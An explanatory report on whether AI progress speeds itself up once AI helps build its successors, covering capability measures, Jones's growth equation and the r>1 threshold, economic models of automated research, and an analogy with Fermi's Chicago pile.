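# Does AI progress speed up past a threshold once AI helps build its successors?

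## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use their existing models to help build new ones. The models write and test software, run experiments and analyse results, which helps produce later models that may do this work better. This feedback loop is commonly called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Researchers disagree about whether the loop can pass a threshold beyond which progress speeds itself up, or whether AI's help changes the pace only gradually.

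By 2026 companies were publishing figures on this question, which had been a thought experiment for decades. Favaro and Clark (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This does not mean that progress was eight times as fast, and Favaro and Clark think that people are still better at research judgment, such as choosing problems and recognising dead ends. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

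Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in a strict and a broad sense. Favaro and Clark use it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which they say has not happened yet. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. The broad sense suits a question about pace, because AI can speed up research long before humans are no longer involved.

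Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter term, meaning progress that keeps getting faster even if computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Such an acceleration is usually called an intelligence explosion if it carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time, though some papers use that phrase only for growth that would reach infinity in a finite time.

### Where AI progress comes from

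A model's abilities depend on training compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Algorithms include the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting it. Data is what the model learns from. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as science problems or programming, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score.

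Better methods let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures this, and effective compute combines it with the amount of hardware used:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times A$$

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, using methods for which A is 1. For its next model, the company has twice the compute and better methods that need only a third as many operations to reach any given capability, so A is now 3. The new run uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵, the number of operations the old methods would have needed to reach the same capability.

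The example leaves out that some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a network design gives a 1.1-fold gain in efficiency at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. The value of A therefore depends on scale, and some of the gain that seems to come from better algorithms may come from using more computing power.

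The balance between the inputs appears to have shifted from compute toward algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, found rapid gains from algorithms but an even larger contribution from growing compute. Anthropic's chief science officer has since written, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). This shift would make the feedback loop more important, because algorithms are the input that AI researchers, human or artificial, improve most directly.

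New algorithms come from research, which has its own inputs. Research labour, written L, is the thinking, coding and analysis that people or AI systems do. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, as opposed to the final training run. For example, a researcher might think of a change to the training procedure, write the code for it, train small models with and without it, and compare them. If the change helps, the researcher tries it at a larger scale, where many promising ideas fail. Only changes that also work at that scale go into the next big model.

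AI can supply more of the labour in this process. It can also reduce the compute that experiments need, by writing faster code or choosing better tests, but it cannot supply more chips. AI's uplift is the factor by which it multiplies the research labour of the people who use it. If a team with AI does the thinking and coding that would otherwise take a team three times its size, the uplift is 3. Progress will speed up by less than that if the team then spends its time waiting for experiments to finish.

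In the full loop, better models provide more research labour, that labour increases research output and algorithmic efficiency, and these gains lead to better models. The most dramatic forecasts concentrate on this loop because a company can complete it without building a chip factory or a power station.

### How to read the two main measures of capability

Showing that AI progress has sped up requires measuring what models can do, not just the inputs used to build them. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) work poorly for this over long periods. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and the test can no longer tell them apart.

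The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, was using 41 of them by June 2026. The index rests on a formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores climb as capability rises. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits C, D and α jointly to models' actual scores. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark.

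Two models from Epoch AI's data illustrate the ECI scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard American high-school math competition. GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, has an ECI of 150. It scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

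Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI does hold that a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a steeper slope means faster progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the size of the intervals, as with IQ, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. This is a serious objection to any claim of acceleration, because stretching or squeezing the vertical axis can turn a straight line into a curve, or the reverse. A change of pace that appears in several measures is harder to dismiss, but the essay warns that the measures may share an artefact.

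METR's time horizon has more natural units. It is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt each one (around eight times in the original work, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). It then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

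A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI itself may need only minutes. For users who want reliability, the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is often the better guide.

The original tasks can no longer measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite then in use, and in November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

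Time horizons are a more reliable measure of the pace of AI progress than of its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be larger still. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons at 80% success with the companies' own data on real work, and found the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam derived those estimates from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, but factors of that size are a good reason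 not to treat a time horizon as a description of what AI can do in an office.

The two measures also scale differently. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Linear growth in the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither curve is the true shape of AI progress.

### The argument since 1965

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people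 how to keep it under control.

Ord notes that Good's argument needs the process to repeat, with each system building the next, and that Good left this implicit. This assumption is also the argument's weak point, because each system might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about recursive self-improvement since 2001, tried to close that gap. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would use each improvement to get better at improving itself. He argued that this process should either stall or keep accelerating, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce steady growth. He relied heavily on the example of human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to ape brains led to an enormous change in what their descendants could do.

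Hanson had argued elsewhere that machine intelligence might make the world economy double within months, but objected to the idea that a single project could race past everyone else. In Hanson's view, ability comes mostly from many small innovations, which thousands of firms produce and then copy or buy from one another, so one team's program would have to outdo all of those firms together.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a continuous take-off in a 2018 essay. Christiano expected that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is fairly good at it, since many groups are trying and a slightly worse version is usually possible slightly sooner. The weaker systems would already have sped up research and the economy by the time the stronger ones arrived. Christiano proposed calling a take-off "slow" if world output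 doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be far faster than any growth in history. In response to the comparison with apes, Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so they should leave fewer large gains to be discovered all at once.

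Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, applied similar reasoning to language models. It argued that researchers would hand over a small share of the work to one generation of models and a larger share to the next, rather than do all the research themselves until a superintelligence suddenly takes over. Anthropic's figures fit this gradual handover well, since AI took over most of the coding while people kept much of the judgment. The figures don't cover what happens when AI takes over the remaining human tasks too, which is the stage where Yudkowsky's argument was always strongest.

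### Three meanings of "threshold"

People on every side of this debate talk about thresholds, and they do not always mean the same thing.

A threshold can mean a breakpoint, a date when the slope of a measured trend changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places one in April 2024, after which the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a larger speedup in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

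A breakpoint shows when a trend changed and by how much, but not why. The 2024 breakpoint roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. More money, more chips or a new training method can each change a trend without any help from automated AI researchers.

"Threshold" can also mean a strength of feedback above which growth speeds itself up. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. The same chips can then supply twice as much AI research labour, but the next doubling takes more work because the easiest ideas have already been found. Successive doublings might take 12, 9, then less than 7 months if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, or 12, 16, then 21 months if the difficulty outweighs the labour. The growth equation expresses the balance between these two effects as a single number, r, which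 equals 1 at the threshold, where they cancel out. Crossing the threshold need not cause any striking change at first, because the growth curves just above and just below it look almost identical until several doublings have passed.

In company policy, a threshold is a line that people choose. Several developers have published safety frameworks that tie particular capabilities to particular safeguards. Kaplan discusses a recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each company would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wants AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building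 their own successors. Such thresholds may be well below the point at which growth would speed itself up, and probably should be, because they are meant to leave time to act.

### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

A discontinuity is a jump in a measure well beyond what its past trend predicted. Progress can be fast without one. A time horizon that doubles every four months, the recent pace that Favaro and Clark cite, grows eightfold in a year, and every point can still lie on the trend. A discontinuity would require a single model whose time horizon was years ahead of the trend. Even the hyperbolic curves in models of an intelligence explosion, which approach infinity at a finite date, are smooth before that date.

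To people outside the companies, though, fast progress can look like a series of jumps, because they see a new model only when a company releases it. If the time horizon doubled every month, the time horizons of two models released six months apart would differ by a factor of 64 without any break in the underlying trend. Ord counts this among the dangers of RSI because larger jumps between releases would cost society the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power.

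## The condition for growth that speeds itself up

Most mathematical models of whether extra research labour offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, but data from industrialised countries did not show this. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) proposed a version that fits the data, in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows.

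### Jones's equation

Applied to AI research, the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. Whether growth speeds itself up depends mainly on the exponents λ and β.

λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes", so λ is usually put below 1. With λ at 0.6, doubling the labour speeds progress up by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and ten times the labour gives only about four times the speed.

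β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With β at 0.5 and a fixed amount of labour, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI research has already made and cannot repeat. Developers removed duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

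If β is above zero, a fixed number of human researchers will therefore see their growth rate fall. A field can keep up a steady rate only by adding researchers. When labour and efficiency both grow exponentially, the right side of the equation has to stay constant, which requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } L}$$

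*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) makes rough estimates of r, which economists call the returns to research effort, by dividing a field's efficiency growth by its labour growth. If labour grows by 4% a year and efficiency by 6%, r is 1.5, which means that efficiency doubles one and a half times for every doubling of cumulative research input. Published estimates of r for different kinds of software vary, with some above 1 and some below.

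### When AI supplies the labour

In Jones's equation, L comes from outside. Human researchers don't multiply because somebody found a better algorithm. Now suppose that AI does all of the research. The amount of labour then depends on how much compute is available to run AI researchers, C, and on how much research each unit of compute can do. If that second quantity rises in proportion to A, then in suitable units

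$$L = C \times A$$

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute is fixed, A is the only variable on the right side that changes. Its exponent combines the original 1 − β with λ, which comes from the extra labour that better algorithms provide. Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago, in equations where AI speeds up the improvement of computer chips.

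Equating efficiency with labour requires an extra assumption, because A measures how little compute it takes to train a model of a given capability, and more efficient training does not by itself let the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe two cases in which labour would rise in proportion to A. In the first, research reduces the compute needed to run a model, so the same chips can run proportionally more copies of it. In the second, a company uses more efficient training to build a more capable model, and the gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues call this last assumption "potentially questionable", and there is little data to test it.

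If each doubling of A multiplies useful labour by 2^η rather than by 2, the condition for acceleration becomes λη > β. The threshold is easier to reach when η is above 1 and harder when it is below 1.

### The three regimes

With compute fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the sign of λ − β settles what happens.

If λ is below β, the growth rate falls as A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "fizzling out", although A never stops growing in this model and may still grow a lot. If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. Economists call this a knife-edge case, because any change in either exponent ends it. If λ is above β, the growth rate rises with A, and progress speeds itself up even without more compute or people.

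Dividing λ > β by β gives r > 1, the form in which most papers state the condition. To keep the growth rate steady while A doubles, research labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). AI supplies a factor of 2, which is exactly enough when r is 1. When r is above 1, it is more than enough, and the next doubling comes sooner.

Ord uses the letter r differently, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls p. Both p and r are above 1 exactly when λ is above β, so they give the same threshold, but away from it their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.2, for example, r is 3 and p is only 1.4, so a reader who mistakes one paper's r for another's could badly misjudge the strength of the loop.

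Cunningham and colleagues define p more generally, as the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. They call this the total elasticity and find it by adding up the effects of every route by which A influences its own improvement. They can therefore include compute, data and the wider economy, and acceleration still requires a total above 1.

### A worked example

With compute fixed, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table shows the results for four values of β, assuming λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

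| β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Growth in A after one year | Growth in A after two years | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 11.2 months | 3.8-fold | 12-fold | never |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 4.2-fold | 23-fold | after about 7.5 years |
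| 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | about 2 weeks | 5.2-fold | about 5,700-fold | after about 2 years |

A vertical asymptote is a date at which the curve rises without limit. It can exist because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time if each is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. With β at 0.5 the doublings take 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on. If T is the length of the first doubling, their sum is

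$$t^{*} = \frac{T}{1 - 2^{\beta-\lambda}}$$

which comes to about 90 months. Solomonoff's version from 1985, as Ord retells it, has rounder numbers. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the curve reaches infinity after four years.

Lowering β from 0.7 to 0.5 moves the model across the threshold, but after one year A has grown 3.8-fold with β at 0.7 and 4.2-fold with β at 0.5. No existing measure of algorithmic efficiency is precise enough to tell these apart. After four years, A has grown about 93-fold and about 2,100-fold, respectively. Crossing the threshold only changes the trend in doubling times from lengthening to shortening. Ord therefore warns that the behaviour of these models near the threshold depends on fine differences, whereas measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

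How quickly an acceleration would unfold depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. If λ were 0.12 and β were 0.1, r would be 1.2, as in the table's third row, but each doubling would be only about 1.4% shorter than the last, and the asymptote would be 36 years away instead of 7.5.

A dramatic speed-up does not prove that a company has crossed the threshold, because a sudden increase in research labour can cause one even below it. If a company's labour rose tenfold overnight, progress would immediately become about four times as fast with λ at 0.6, whatever the value of β. If r were below 1, the speed-up would then slowly fade.

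The handover from people to AI is likely to make the crossing even more gradual. Suppose human and AI labour add up and the number of humans stays fixed. While AI does a tenth of the work, a 1% rise in A increases total labour by only 0.1%. Progress starts to speed itself up once AI's share of the labour exceeds 1/r. With r at 1.2, that share is five-sixths, or an uplift of 6. With r at 3, it is one-third, or an uplift of 1.5. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough.

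### Automation and explosive growth

The economic argument that automation could make growth explosive comes largely from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones that first circulated in 2017. One of the two Joneses is the Charles Jones of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues credit the paper and Tom Davidson's 2023 framework with founding the economics of recursive self-improvement.

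Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of a process that goes back to the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, research consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. The outcome then depends on how automation proceeds:

- If machines take over some tasks and automation stops there, research gets a one-off boost. The tasks left to people then set the pace, and in the usual case long-run growth is no faster than before.
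- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth can be faster but steady. A fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing research workforce.
- If machines take over every task, growth can explode. New ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas.

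For the last case they study a simplified equation, dA/dt = A^(1+φ), in which φ plays the part of λ − β. If φ is positive, A reaches infinity at the date

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{\varphi A_0^{\varphi}}$$

where A₀ is the starting level. If φ is negative, growth slows down even though machines do all of the research.

There are two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. This happens when goods production is fully automated and technology keeps improving at a steady pace. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity at a particular date, which can happen when research is fully automated.

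Their feedback loop runs through the whole economy, because machines accumulate as output grows. The software loop holds compute fixed, so it depends on better algorithms alone. This may explain why economists who study the broader question often expect less from automating research than from automating production. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the macroeconomics of advanced AI, conclude that machines able to build more machines would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research would speed up that transformation but might not produce it on its own. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the two kinds of loop. In their model of many research sectors, growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, so a software loop too weak to cause an explosion on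 its own could still contribute to one.

Full automation is not always necessary. Aghion and colleagues show that if tasks can substitute for one another somewhat more easily, automating a large enough share of them can be enough. The last step of their published proof was wrong, but Jones credits the economist Phil Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion even for tasks that are complements. In that model, some tasks always remain human-only, but growth still explodes if their share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough at the rest.

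Aghion and colleagues also describe obstacles to growth that AI would not remove. Some ideas are hard to find because a person needs decades to learn what is already known, and AI might escape that limit. But others are hard to find because the good ones are running out, and AI might replace researchers without adding to the ideas left to find. An essential process that resists improvement could also hold back the rest of the economy. Computers became roughly a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, but economic growth did not speed up.

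### What the simple model leaves out

The model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Both are needed because running more copies of a model doesn't complete the tasks it cannot do, and a model that becomes more capable but no more efficient has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

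Chan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation. If no crowd of mediocre researchers can match a genius, a gain in capability may be worth far more than the simple model implies, and the true r may be higher than the estimates. Both arguments seem right to me, but in different situations. Tadepalli's applies when capability lags behind, and Chan and colleagues' applies when capability is what improves.

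The model also keeps λ and β constant, however far A rises. A constant λ implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the example of a robot factory to show why this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but somebody has to develop those tools too.

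Trammell's result depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep pace with the growing supply of labour, the usual threshold still applies. If they improve somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely, so an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

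Changing exponents could also produce a temporary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the loop may be strong enough to speed itself up for a while, then weaken as it runs short of some input, such as data or compute for experiments. Even a temporary acceleration could matter a great deal if it lasted many doublings.

Ord questions the use of a fixed power of A. If each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, the speed of improvement could be proportional to A log A. Efficiency would then grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. A company that measured returns over a limited range could not rule out this kind of growth, or be sure that its acceleration would last.

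### Why nobody expects infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A will actually reach infinity. Real algorithms and hardware have limits that the equation leaves out. Chan and colleagues add that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can operate only so fast. They conclude that r must eventually fall below 1, although nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The equation also treats feedback as instantaneous, and Ord shows that a loop made of separate cycles cannot take A to infinity in finite time unless the cycles shrink towards zero length.

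The asymptote is better understood as a date before which the model must fail. The model could still be useful until it fails, just as an exponential curve describes the early spread of an epidemic even though the number of people it can infect is finite.

Human population growth is a real example of growth that speeds itself up. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the population was about 200 million in the year 0, and its next five doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, so each doubling of people more than doubled what they could produce. If that pattern had continued, the population would have become infinite within decades. Instead, growth slowed as families chose to have fewer children, which had nothing to do with the supply of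 ideas.

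## What phase transitions in physics do and do not show

People who talk about a threshold in AI progress often borrow from physics. In a phase transition, a material's behaviour changes abruptly when a smoothly changing quantity, such as temperature, reaches a critical value. For example, water on a stove at sea level gets steadily hotter until it reaches 100°C, and then it turns to steam.

When water boils, it jumps to about 1,600 times its original volume, with no stable state in between. Physicists call this a first-order transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a competition between two states, in which conditions gradually change to favour one over the other, until the dominant state switches. The old state can persist past the switching point. For example, very clean water sometimes stays liquid above 100°C, then boils violently when disturbed.

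Other transitions are continuous. As an iron magnet heats up, its magnetism weakens and reaches zero without a jump at about 770°C. Above that temperature, iron can no longer stay magnetised by itself. A threshold can therefore be sharp even if nothing jumps when a system crosses it.

### The Chicago pile

A nuclear chain reaction is the closest physical comparison for AI that helps build AI, because its output is also its input. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission.

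If k is 0.9994, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 55% of its size after 1,000 generations. If k is 1.0006, it grows to about 182%. After 10,000 generations, the first burst has shrunk 400-fold and the second has grown 400-fold.

Uranium also releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so a pile with k below 1 never goes completely quiet. If S stray neutrons appear in each generation, the population settles at

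$$N = S\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-k}$$

This is 100 times S when k is 0.99 and about 1,700 times S when k is 0.9994. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, so the population keeps growing.

Enrico Fermi and his team first took a pile past that point on 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago. They had stacked layers of graphite and uranium, with strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium to hold k down. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how they predicted the crossing. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. The reading was 42 counts per minute at 15 layers, 4,400 at 51 and 12,400 at 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by each reading, which gave a number that would reach zero at the critical size. This number fell from 390 to 25 to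 9.5. The team extrapolated the curve to zero at about the 56th layer, and they stopped building at the 57th.

Yudkowsky used the story in his 2008 debate with Hanson. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts how Fermi had the last control rod pulled out in steps. Each time, the neutron count rose and levelled off, as expected with k below 1. Before the final step, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did. With k at 1.0006, the reaction ran for 28 minutes, doubling every two minutes. (Fermi's report gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium out.) Yudkowsky argued that a regular, repetitive cycle can still produce a drastic change, so it would have been disastrously wrong to expect 57 layers to behave much like 56.

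Yudkowsky has also used Fermi's pile against Christiano's argument that somewhat weaker AI systems will come before very powerful ones. He replied that an almost critical pile did exist before the critical one, but only an hour before. This is a good objection to the view that a continuous path must leave plenty of time. But the hour reflects how fast Fermi's team could move a rod. The equivalent interval for AI depends on how fast models take over research tasks, and the physics of uranium has no bearing on that.

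### Why the pile did not explode

Fermi could stop the reaction without hurrying because some neutrons are released late. More than 99% are "prompt" and appear almost the instant an atom splits. For uranium-235, about 0.65% are "delayed" and come from unstable fragments of the split atom, seconds or even a minute later.

This small share of delayed neutrons controls the speed of a slightly supercritical pile. With k at 1.0006, prompt neutrons alone give a multiplication factor of only about 0.994, so the reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons and can grow only as they arrive. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives typical generation times of 12.5 seconds for delayed neutrons and 0.00005 seconds for prompt ones. Weighting these by their shares gives an average of about 0.08 seconds. At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about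 1,150 generations, or a minute and a half, which is close to what happened in Chicago. If every neutron were prompt, the same k would multiply the reaction more than 100,000-fold in one second.

A pile therefore has another threshold, at a k of about 1.0065, where prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Baker, Bistline and colleagues, 1945) describes an experiment that briefly crossed it at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory. The team dropped a slug of uranium through a hole in a larger assembly, which kept the combination above the threshold for only about a hundredth of a second. In that time the number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion.

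### Matching the pile to AI research

The two loops can be lined up as follows.

| In the pile | In AI research |
|---|---|
| Neutrons in flight | The pace of progress |
| Stray neutrons from spontaneous fission | Research that people do without AI |
| One neutron generation | One model generation |
| k | The factor by which one model generation changes the pace of the next, with computing power and staff fixed |
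| Delayed neutrons | Slow steps in each cycle, such as large training runs |

If each model generation doubles algorithmic efficiency, the growth equation puts AI's version of k at 2^(λ−β), which is above 1 when λ is above β. The comparison then supports a sharp change in growth regime, because a loop with k slightly below 1 amplifies each human contribution until its effect fades, while a loop with k slightly above 1 keeps growing without further human input.

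The growth equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so it leaves out AI research's counterpart to delayed neutrons, which is the time each model generation takes. If that time is months, AI research could cross the threshold and still move slowly enough for people to react. That protection would weaken if companies found improvements that need no big training run, such as better software around an existing model, and those improvements became strong enough to sustain the feedback loop on their own.

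The comparison does not support the idea of a jump in capability. The neutron count in Chicago had been rising all afternoon, and it kept rising without a jump when k passed 1. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term future of AI, thinks people confuse this with the history of nuclear weapons, which does contain an enormous jump. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful. But that jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate strength between them. It had little to do with critical mass, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

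The shape of the growth differs too. Above the threshold, the neutron count in a pile with a fixed k doubles at regular intervals instead of ever shorter ones. Below the threshold, the count levels off, whereas AI would keep improving.

The most serious mismatch concerns k. Fermi could calculate it from foil readings and set it with a strip of cadmium. It then stayed almost constant, and he only occasionally had to move the strip a centimetre or two, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure. No instrument measures the feedback strength of AI research, which also drifts as models improve, because AI takes over more of the work, the easiest ideas run out and experiments compete for computing power. In a pile at low power, by contrast, the growing number of neutrons does not change k.

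Yudkowsky admitted much of this in 2008. He wrote that a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so self-improving AI would not grow as smoothly as a chain reaction in a heap of uranium. He still thought it reasonable to look at the process as a whole and ask for its average multiplication factor.

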